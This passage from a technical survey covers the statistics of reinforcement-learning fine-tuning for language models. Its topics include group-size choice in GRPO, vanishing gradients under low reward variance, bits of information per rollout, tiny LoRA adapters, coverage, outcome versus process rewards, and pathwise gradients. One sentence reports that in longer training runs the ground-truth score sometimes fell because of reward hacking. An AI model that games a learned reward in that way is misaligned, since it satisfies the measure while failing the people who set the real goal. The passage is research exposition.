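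A perfect critic that gives one baseline per prompt would therefore remove only the $c_3$ term. On five datasets, Gong and colleagues found $c_3$ to be between 0.91 and 1.01 times $c_2$, so with groups of 8 this term makes up about an eighth of the noise within prompts. This agrees with earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who measured gradient errors on 500 arithmetic questions for three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. At $G=8$ the group baseline gave nearly as small an error as the true expected reward, and at $G=32$ the two were almost indistinguishable. PPO's critic could in principle do better than either, since its baseline also changes from token to token.

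If the budget is fixed at $N=BG$ rollouts per step, larger groups mean fewer prompts. The error becomes

$$\frac1N\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $G$ to zero gives the best group size, $G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, which does not depend on the budget. Zhou and colleagues, who derived a close approximation to this result, called the best size universal because it depends only on the data and the model. They tested it by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. Groups of 32 gave the best accuracy at every checkpoint except the earliest, although over five runs most of the differences were not statistically significant. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH dataset, groups of 64 did best at two budgets and groups of 128 did best at the largest budget, but these were single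 runs.

Later work by Gong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the first paper, weakens the claim of universality because the best group size changed between datasets and during training. Their measurements at step 150 imply a best group size of about 4 for converting numbers between bases, 6 for decimal arithmetic, 7 for prime factorisation, 18 for GSM8K and 24 for the competition problems in DAPO-Math-17k.

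How much a poorly chosen group size increases the error also depends on the dataset. With the constants for GSM8K, the error at $G=8$ is only 4% above the minimum and the error at $G=64$ is 10% above it, which may be why Zhou and colleagues found so few significant differences. With the constants for base conversion, the error at $G=64$ is about five times the minimum.

Gong and colleagues propose re-estimating the best size as training proceeds, which added 7% to 10% to training time. On ten mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.1%, compared with 44.2%, 41.4% and 44.5% for fixed sizes of 16, 32 and 64. The theory doesn't explain the dip at 32, which is much larger than the adaptive method's lead, so the comparison is weak evidence for the method. The formula also describes a simplified algorithm that omits division by the standard deviation, clipping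 and a KL penalty.

### When the true gradient is close to zero

More rollouts bring the estimate closer to the true gradient, which is little use if the true gradient is itself tiny. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that this happens whenever the policy's own responses to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

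$V(x)$ is the expected reward on the prompt, $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses. The bound applies even if the expected reward is far from the best possible. In the one-parameter policy, the gradient exactly equals the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$.

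Low variance in the reward is a different problem from high variance in the gradient estimate. If every reward shrinks tenfold, the true gradient and its noise shrink by the same factor, and a higher learning rate restores the original update. But a higher learning rate does not help when only some prompts have low reward variance, because it scales up the other prompts' gradients by the same factor.

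Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small pre-trained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts whose rewards were low and hardly varied. On one of them, NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

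Poor sampling could also produce that pattern, since a policy that never finds a good response cannot learn from it. To rule this out, they built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. Policy gradient training still barely improved the reward on inputs with low reward variance, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on the same inputs. For language models, the best remedy they found was a short supervised stage before PPO. On NarrativeQA, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after a full supervised stage when that stage used only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps.

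Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so scores of 0.500 and 0.501 count the same as scores of 0 and 1. But closer scores lower the reward variance, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to that variance to the power $-1/3$. A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises the minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for a policy with a separate parameter for every response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good response a very high score.

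In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a large existing reward model as the "ground truth" in place of human judgement. They trained five other reward models on its preferences and used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO. On the policy's own responses, the five had accuracies between 59% and 66%, and reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63 after rescaling to a common range. A sixth reward kept the ground truth's ranking but compressed the scores, which gave it an accuracy of 100% and a variance of 0.11.

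The squeezed reward raised the ground-truth score more slowly than the less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the learned reward models did better than training on the ground truth, which had a variance of 0.26. After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and $-0.28$ with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward functions, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

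The advantage of high variance was also temporary. In longer runs with the learned reward models, the ground-truth score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score for every starting model, but it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the ground-truth score. The best reward model also differed between starting models, as the theory predicts, because reward variance depends on which responses the policy tends to give.

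Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. If the differences between those scores had all shrunk by the same factor, this would undo the shrinkage, but it would also magnify any random errors in the scores by that factor.

The policy's initial probabilities, as well as the gradient's variance, affect which responses gain probability. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that a mediocre response can delay training for arbitrarily long if it starts out more likely than the best one. The mediocre response earns more than the average reward, so its probability grows while the better response stays unlikely. A reward model that scores the mediocre response too low can then speed up learning. For the same reason, they found that partial credit from a verifier can slow training when the policy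 is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

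## How much one rollout can teach, and why the starting model matters

More rollouts reduce the noise in a gradient estimate, but each reward also carries a limited amount of information, whatever the algorithm does with it. Information theory measures that amount in bits. An outcome with probability $q$ carries $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit and a 1-in-1,024 event carries 10. If a rollout passes the verifier with probability $p$, its pass-or-fail reward carries on average

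$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}$$

This is 1 bit at $p=0.5$, 0.47 bits at $p=0.1$ and 0.08 bits at $p=0.01$. The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time also yields 0.08 bits per rollout.

### At most one bit per rollout

A gradient has billions of coordinates, and it may seem that such a long list of numbers must hold more than one bit. John Schulman, who also led the work on PPO, explains why it doesn't in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article published by an AI company in September 2025. The update from one rollout is the gradient of its log-probability, $S$, multiplied by its advantage, $A$. The policy chose the rollout before seeing the reward, so $S$ contains nothing new about the unknown reward function $R$. Only $A$ does, and therefore

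$$I(SA;R)\le H(A)$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that the update reveals about $R$, given everything training has already revealed. With a pass-or-fail reward and a fixed baseline, $A$ has two possible values and $H(A)$ is at most 1. The same reasoning applies to PPO's critic. It can spread a reward over the tokens of a response, but it learned to do so from earlier rewards and adds no information of its own.

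Rollouts in a group often yield less than one bit of information each. Suppose eight rollouts on a mathematics problem give the answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9, and the verifier checks only the final answer. The correct answer is 12, 15, 9 or something else, so the eight rewards can form only four patterns. They therefore carry at most 2 bits in total, or a quarter of a bit per rollout.

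Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares these amounts with pre-training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Much of that is predictable from context, and Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of new information for most of pre-training. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a competition mathematics test, and a later version used about 23,000. A rollout of more than 10,000 tokens that ends in one pass-or-fail reward supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token, a factor of 30,000 below pre-training. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that a rollout takes a million tokens, which puts the factor in the millions.

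The gap in running time is even wider, because a model can process all the tokens of a training document in parallel but has to generate a rollout one token at a time.

The information gained per unit of compute is the number of rollouts per unit of compute multiplied by the bits per rollout. The number of rollouts depends on their length, and the bits per rollout depend on the success rate. If a task's answer is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 and the model guesses at random, showing it the right token supplies 16.6 bits. Marking one guess right or wrong supplies 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less.

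The gap narrows as the model improves, but marking a model's guess right or wrong never gives more information on average than showing it the answer. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and those probabilities are accurate, showing it the answer gives 1.49 bits on average, while marking an answer it samples gives 0.91 bits. With only two possible answers, both kinds of feedback give the same information.

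All of this is arithmetic, apart from Ord's estimates of token counts and of the 3 bits. We can only guess how much of a training run falls in the inefficient range. If every tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same amount of computing, a model that starts at one in 100,000 spends most of its training at success rates where rewards provide almost no information. If every tenfold fall in the error rate takes the same amount instead, the model passes through the low range quickly. Neither assumption has firm support for reinforcement learning.

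### How small an update is enough

If rewards supply few bits, a model should be able to store what it learns from them in few parameters. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction to it. The correction is the product of a tall matrix and a wide one, and the tall matrix's width is the correction's rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 16.8 million.

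One of the training runs used about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset with 32 rollouts each. At 1 bit per rollout, that is at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 3 million parameters. As predicted, rank-1 adapters matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning on MATH and GSM8K when each method used its best learning rate. On a larger and harder dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved along nearly the same curve with full fine-tuning and with adapters of every size tested. But in supervised training, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

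Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further, with an adapter that can have as few as one trained parameter. The adapter multiplies a short trained vector by fixed random matrices and shares the vector across layers. They used GRPO to train 13 parameters on GSM8K, which raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

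Those 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run made three passes through 7,500 problems with 4 rollouts per problem, so it generated 90,000 rollouts and could have received up to 90,000 bits, but the finished adapter can hold at most 208. Nearly everything needed to solve the problems must already have been in the frozen weights, which may also be why some runs improve a model with very few prompts. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changes the style of the answers, for example by making them longer, but they did not test this.

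The 15-point gain probably overstates how much the model learned about mathematics. In another of the paper's evaluations, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, so part of the gain may come from adapting to a particular prompt format. Harder tests give a better picture. Training 13 parameters on difficult MATH problems raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. Nobody has shown the same effect outside mathematics.

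These experiments are consistent with the one-bit ceiling but don't prove it. They show that a small change to the model is enough, which would also be true if rollouts supplied far more information than the model used.

### Whether the bits are the right ones

Reinforcement learning can improve a model quickly even though it provides few bits of information. One explanation is that these bits concern exactly the outcome the trainer wants, while most of the bits in pre-training concern something else. Ord concedes part of this, since much of the internet is text whose exact wording has little value, such as hastily written comments.

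Morris and colleagues offer a more specific version of the argument as a hypothesis. A worked solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so supervised training has to fit the phrasing along with the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, only the features that affect success are correlated with the reward, so the others average out over many rollouts. The weak results of supervised training with 13 parameters are consistent with this hypothesis, but those runs used solutions that the model had not written, which could also explain the difference from reinforcement learning.

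A model that already succeeds sometimes is only a few bits per prompt away from one that succeeds nearly always. If a policy answers as before but discards every failed response, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy is exactly $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the original's success rate on the prompt. If the original succeeds a quarter of the time, that is 2 bits, whether the responses have 10 tokens or 10,000. Memorising someone else's 10,000-token solution takes far more, about 10,000 bits at roughly 1 bit per token, the figure Thinking Machines gives for typical datasets.

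A rare success carries more information than a common one. At $p=0.01$, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure 0.014. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.08 bits per rollout. A policy with that success rate needs 100 rollouts on average to produce one success, and together they supply about 8 bits. Selecting the successes and using them as supervised examples doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed per success, because the program still has to generate the failures.

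The one-bit ceiling also depends on the form of the reward. A program that marks each of 50 steps right or wrong can supply up to 50 bits per rollout, though whether models learn faster from such feedback is an empirical question. A graded score stored as a 32-bit number can supply up to 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Thinking Machines adds that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, since an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations could learn more from the same episode.

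The human comparisons used to train a reward model also limit the information in its scores. Each comparison carries at most 1 bit, so 10,000 comparisons carry at most 10,000 bits about what people prefer. The scores cannot contain more new information about human preferences than that, however many rollouts the reward model scores. Anything else in the scores comes from the reward model's pre-training or from its errors.

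Ord hypothesises another way to reconcile the low count of bits with the success of reinforcement learning, which is that the method produces deep skill in the areas developers train on but less of the unplanned breadth that came with pre-training. Ord's examples are game-playing systems, such as a Go program that was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. The low count of bits doesn't imply this hypothesis, because a few well-chosen bits could in principle change behaviour on many tasks.

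### Twenty choices

The distance of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits grows slowly as the success probability $p$ falls, but the average number of rollouts needed to find a success grows as $1/p$. Suppose a task consists of 20 independent choices between two options, and the reward is 1 only if all 20 are right. Random guessing succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, so the policy that always succeeds is 20 bits away, but guessing takes $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ rollouts on average to find the first success. A search that never repeated a failed combination would still need about half that many.

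If a program checks each choice as the policy makes it, and the policy can guess again after a mistake, each choice takes two tries on average, so the whole task takes 40.

The starting model matters as much as the feedback:

| Accuracy on each choice | Chance that all 20 are right | Average rollouts to first full success | Average tries if each choice is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
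| 0.8 | 0.012 | 87 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 8 | 22 |

Raising the accuracy on each choice from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the number of rollouts by a factor of more than 100,000. It doesn't even halve the number of checked tries. Pass-or-fail feedback on whole responses is thus workable for a good starting model and hopeless for a poor one. (A rollout contains 20 choices, so 8 rollouts still involve about 160 choices, compared with 22 checked tries.)

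### Coverage

Theorists describe a starting model's chance of producing good responses as its coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy. It is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up. In the 20-choice task, if $\pi^*$ always succeeds, the coefficient equals the number of rollouts in the table.

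This definition takes the maximum over all prompts, so one hopeless prompt makes the coefficient enormous even if the model does well on every other. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, avoid this by measuring how often coverage fails:

$$\text{Cov}_N=P_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of a target policy's responses that the starting model $\hat\pi$ is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the target policy is. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, to succeed. They say that algorithms such as GRPO probably need coverage too, but that this is less well understood.

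Coverage differs from the loss that developers minimise in pre-training. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 under the data distribution, and a model learns from 100 examples. The response has a 90% chance of never appearing, in which case the best-fitting model gives it probability zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the model is then infinite, although coverage fails on only 0.1% of responses. The difference matters for long sequences, because the divergence adds up over tokens and can grow in proportion to length. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage without that growth.

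They also trained models on a synthetic task about finding paths through graphs. The divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large $N$, coverage better predicted success with $N$ samples. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was therefore not always the best one to sample from. It may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning either, though the experiment did not test this.

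### Reward queries and sampling

A lack of coverage doesn't always require collecting more rewards. Foster and colleagues count the responses an algorithm samples separately from the responses it collects rewards for. In PPO and GRPO, the two counts are normally the same.

Their theorems concern a simplified policy in which each response has a fixed list of $d$ numerical features, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature:

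$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. They assume that some choice of weights gives the ideal policy, which means that differences in reward are a weighted sum of differences in features. An algorithm can then use the rewards for a varied set of responses to predict the reward of a response it has never tried. The number of reward queries it needs depends on $d$ and the desired accuracy, not on the number of possible responses.

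The algorithm still has to find a response with a high predicted reward, and it can only obtain responses by sampling. Foster and colleagues prove that if $d$ is large enough, any algorithm must either query the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of $C_{\text{cov}}$ and $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. In the proof, one good response is hidden among many. The algorithm can search through the possible weights, which takes exponentially long in $d$, or draw from the starting model until the good response appears.

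The term with $\beta$ accounts for the KL penalty, which limits even the ideal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal policy never multiplies a response's probability by more than $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. If the starting model guesses in the 20-choice task, the ideal policy under that penalty would get all the choices right only about 2% of the time.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly achieves the minimum number of both reward queries and samples. It draws many pairs of responses from the starting model and queries rewards only for pairs that differ in a way that earlier pairs did not. It then fits a reward predictor to the results. To answer a prompt, it draws more responses from the starting model and accepts each with a probability that rises exponentially with its predicted reward. The number of reward queries stays small regardless of coverage,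 while the number of samples grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$.

This would help most where rewards are expensive, as with human judgements, and sampling takes little compute. But the final policy is slow to use, because each answer can take on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws from the starting model. Foster and colleagues also prove that, even with good coverage, no algorithm can be efficient in both rewards and computing time if it explores only with policies of the simplified form above. They report no experiments with language models, and a real network's features change during training.

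### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse algorithms closer to those in use. They assume that every prompt has exactly one correct response, made up of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $k$. The features are again fixed, so training changes only the final layer. They also assume that, with the right weights, the correct next token outscores every wrong one by a margin of at least $\gamma$ whenever all earlier tokens are correct.

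If the starting model gives the correct response to a prompt probability $\alpha$, a version of REINFORCE can bring the expected error on such prompts down to $\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a whole set of prompts, $\alpha$ becomes the likelihood quantile, which is the probability that the starting model falls short of on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts. Suppose a model gives the correct response a probability of at least 0.01 on 95% of prompts, and does no better than random guessing on the rest. An error slightly above 5% then takes on the order of $120/\gamma^2$ queries. Getting well below 5% can take $k^N/\gamma^2$, which is the barrier in question.

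Process rewards, which mark each token right or wrong as the model writes it, reduce the worst case from about $k^N$ queries with outcome rewards to about $Nk$. In the 20-choice task, where $k=2$ and $N=20$, these are 1,048,576 and 40 queries. The theorems also show that every algorithm that uses only the starting model and outcome rewards needs about $k^N$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, on some problem in this class. A better baseline or a different clipping rule therefore cannot remove this worst case.

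More pre-training doesn't help much in the worst case either. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ supervised examples, any pre-training method can leave the model no better than guessing on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. With many more, supervised training alone reduces the error to about $\varepsilon$, so training on outcome rewards adds little.

Bay and Yearick calculate that more than half of groups of 8 rollouts would contain both correct and incorrect responses, so real models fall between guessing and mastery on many problems. On those problems $1/\alpha$ is small and outcome rewards work well. The assumption of one correct response also overstates the barrier, because a mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions and the success rate is the sum of their probabilities.

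Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrate the barrier with a small artificial task that has 32 clusters of prompts and 128-token responses. After pre-training, the model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ on four of the clusters. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards left all four near zero after 4,000 steps of 1,024 rollouts, about 4 million in all, while process rewards improved them. At such low probabilities, 4 million rollouts had almost no chance of containing a success, so the failure with outcome rewards was expected and does little to test the theory.

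They also sampled 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from both an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and its post-trained version. The post-trained model did better overall, but each model failed all 64 attempts at some problems. This is weak evidence of a barrier, because 64 failures don't rule out a success rate of 1%.

The process rewards in these theorems are also unusually informative. They come from a checker that recognises the only correct next token at every position, so anyone with the checker could use it to write out correct responses for supervised training. In this setting, supervised training needs no more prompts than reinforcement learning does. Real process rewards come from people or another model, both of which can make mistakes.

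### When outcome rewards are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that outcome rewards need more data than process rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, $H$. In their offline setting, the algorithm must learn from $n$ scored responses that an earlier policy has already produced. They assume that the total reward is the sum of per-step rewards and that the true reward function belongs to a known set $\mathcal R$.

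The method fits a step-by-step reward function whose totals match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then uses it as if it were a process reward. For any new policy, the error in its predicted total reward is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures coverage one step at a time. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the earlier policy take a particular action in a particular state.

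A variant of the 20-choice task shows how much this can help. The reward is now the fraction of choices that are right, and the recorded responses are random guesses. A perfect policy makes each correct choice twice as often as the guesser did, so $C_{\text{sa}}=2$, although it produces the full correct response $2^{20}$ times as often. The reward is a sum of 20 separate effects plus a constant, so 21 suitably varied responses are enough to solve for all of them, even if no response is entirely correct.

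This advantage disappears with the original all-or-nothing reward. The last choice earns a reward only if the previous 19 were right, so the state has to include whether they were. The guesser reaches the rewarded state and makes the right final choice once in $2^{20}$ attempts, while a perfect policy does so every time. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is therefore about a million, and the bound gives no guarantee until $n$ is even larger.

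The two kinds of theorem are therefore compatible. Jia and colleagues show that outcome rewards are sufficient when the data cover the steps of a good response, and the barrier appears when the starting model rarely or never produces such data. Language models often lack this coverage because the state is normally all the text written so far. Only one response leads to each complete text, so at the last token $C_{\text{sa}}$ is as large as the ratio for whole responses. Jia and colleagues' theorem helps only if different partial responses can count as the same state, for instance because they reached the same intermediate result.

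Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reconcile the results by considering computation. An algorithm may learn an accurate reward model from a modest number of scored responses, but it still has to find a response that the model scores highly. That search can take exponentially many queries, even if they all go to the learned model and require no new labels. Foster and colleagues' distinction between reward queries and sampling leads to the same conclusion.

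Process rewards can also be computed from outcomes. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy, which measures how much a step changes that policy's expected reward, can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best. Using only the expected reward after the step as the process reward can lead to a worse policy. A training program can estimate the advantage by sampling several completions from before and after a step and comparing their success rates.

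This estimate also requires coverage. In the 20-choice task with a guessing policy, a correct first choice raises the success rate only from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-19}$, and detecting this takes on the order of a million completions. If the policy is right on 90% of choices, completions succeed 13.5% of the time after a correct first choice and never after a wrong one. Twenty completions then confirm a correct first choice about 95% of the time.

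## What changes in theory when the reward and the generator are differentiable

Because a reward model is a neural network, software can compute both its score and the score's slopes, which show how the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO use only the score. A pathwise gradient estimator also uses the slopes, and in favourable cases one rollout then gives as accurate an estimate as thousands of rollouts would with the score alone.

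### Two gradients with the same average

Suppose a generator outputs a single number $x$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and training adjusts $\mu$. A program can draw $x$ in two steps. It first draws noise $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian with mean 0, then adds the mean, $x=\mu+\epsilon$. Splitting the sampling up this way, so that the random part no longer involves the parameter, is called reparameterisation. The expected reward becomes

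$$J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[R(\mu+\epsilon)\big]$$

Since the distribution of $\epsilon$ doesn't depend on $\mu$, the derivative can move inside the average:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\mu}=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[R'(\mu+\epsilon)\big]$$

The pathwise estimate from one rollout is the slope of the reward at the sampled output. For a generator with many parameters, $x=g(\epsilon,\theta)$, the chain rule multiplies this slope by the slope of the output with respect to $\theta$. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the many continuous distributions for which this works.

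The score-function estimate for the same generator is $R(x)\,\epsilon$, because the gradient of the Gaussian's log-probability is $x-\mu=\epsilon$. Integration by parts turns one average into the other. If $\nu$ is the density of the noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x)\,\epsilon]=-\int R(x)\,\nu'(x-\mu)\,dx=\int R'(x)\,\nu(x-\mu)\,dx=\mathbb{E}[R'(x)]$$

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) restates this as a lemma for any policy that adds noise to a mean, provided the reward has no jumps. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general conditions. The pathwise gradient is valid if the reward varies continuously with the parameters for every value of the noise, whereas the score-function gradient needs only the probabilities to vary continuously.

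### How much noise the slope removes

Now let the generator output $d$ independent numbers, $x_i=\mu_i+\epsilon_i$, and let the reward be their sum. Raising any $\mu_i$ by 1 raises the expected reward by 1, so every coordinate of the true gradient is 1. The pathwise estimate of each coordinate is also 1 in every rollout, so its variance is zero.

With the mean reward as its baseline, the score-function estimate for coordinate $i$ is

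$$\Big(\sum_j \epsilon_j\Big)\epsilon_i=\epsilon_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j\epsilon_i$$

Its average is 1, the correct value. The first term has variance 2 and each of the other $d-1$ terms has variance 1, so the total variance is $d+1$. With $d = 1{,}000$ outputs, the score-function method needs 1,001 rollouts to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

Most of that noise comes from not knowing how much each output contributed to the reward. If the reward were given as $d$ separate numbers, one per output, the score-function estimate for each coordinate would be $\epsilon_i^2$, which has a variance of 2 regardless of $d$. Mohamed and colleagues point out that differentiation separates these contributions automatically, because each parameter's gradient includes only the path from that parameter to the reward.

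Each rollout also returns $d$ partial derivatives instead of one score, so the one-bit limit for a pass-or-fail reward doesn't apply. A reward model's derivatives, like its scores, are still limited by the number of human comparisons it was trained on.

The pathwise estimate's advantage depends on the reward being smooth. For example, with a single output $x$, the reward $R(x)=x+0.1\sin(100x)$ is a straight line plus a ripple that never changes the reward by more than 0.1. The true gradient is still 1 to many decimal places, but the slope, $1+10\cos(100x)$, swings between $-9$ and 11, so the pathwise estimate has a variance of about 50. The score-function estimate has a variance of about 2, almost the same as without the ripple. Mohamed and colleagues cite a bound on the pathwise variance in terms of the square of the reward's steepest slope. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions,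 but it is only useful if the slopes are moderate.

A learned reward could easily contain ripples like this, because training on comparisons fits the differences between scores and doesn't directly fit the slopes. An error of 0.1 hardly affects which response scores higher.

### Jumps in the reward

Suppose the reward is 1 if $x\geq0$ and 0 otherwise. At $\mu=0$, increasing the mean raises the probability of success at a rate of 0.40, the height of the Gaussian at its centre. But the reward is flat on both sides of the jump, so the pathwise estimate is zero in every rollout, and averaging more rollouts doesn't correct it. Integration by parts produces an extra term at the jump, which the pathwise estimate omits, and in this example that term is the entire gradient.

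The score-function estimate with a baseline of 0.5 is $|\epsilon|/2$, which averages 0.40 with a variance of only 0.09.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use this step in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* to explain failures in robotics. A differentiable simulator is a physics program that also computes slopes, but the outcome of throwing a ball at a wall jumps at the point where the ball goes from hitting the wall to clearing it. In the step example, the pathwise estimates all equal zero, so their measured variance is also zero, and the estimate would look perfect to anyone who checked only the variance.

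Replacing the jump in the reward with a steep ramp makes the pathwise gradient correct on average but barely helps in practice. If the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, the slope is 1,000 on the ramp and zero elsewhere. About one rollout in 2,500 lands on the ramp, so a batch of 1,000 has a 67% chance of missing it. When that happens, the gradient estimate and its sample variance are both zero, although the true per-rollout variance is about 400. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias".

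Suh and colleagues compared the two gradients on several simulated tasks. The pathwise gradient did better when one block pushed another through a soft spring, but the score-function gradient did better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. In a task with friction, the pathwise gradient improved faster at first, but performance collapsed when the block slid off a box. In a tennis-like game with a 21-parameter controller, the pathwise gradient produced a policy that still missed many balls. They conclude that the choice of gradient can affect which solution training reaches, as well as how fast it gets there.

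### Long chains of steps

Many generators produce their output in a sequence of steps, each computed from the one before, $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,\theta)$. The effect of step $k$ on a later step $t$ is then a product:

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_k}=\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t-1}}{\partial s_{t-2}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_{k+1}}{\partial s_k}$$

Each factor is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the previous one. If every step magnifies a small change by 10%, 100 steps magnify it by a factor of nearly 14,000, and the gradient explodes. If every step shrinks the change by 10%, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps, and the gradient vanishes.

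*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman et al., 2021) demonstrates the problem on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The loss looked smooth when averaged over the policy's random choices, but the variance of the pathwise gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Backpropagating through 400 steps never produced a useful policy, despite an extensive search over training settings. Capping the size of the gradient didn't help either.

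Cutting the chain into shorter pieces worked only within a narrow range of lengths, and it biases the gradient by leaving out long-range effects. With short pieces, the robot typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. PPO, which doesn't need gradients from the simulator, easily beat all of these runs.

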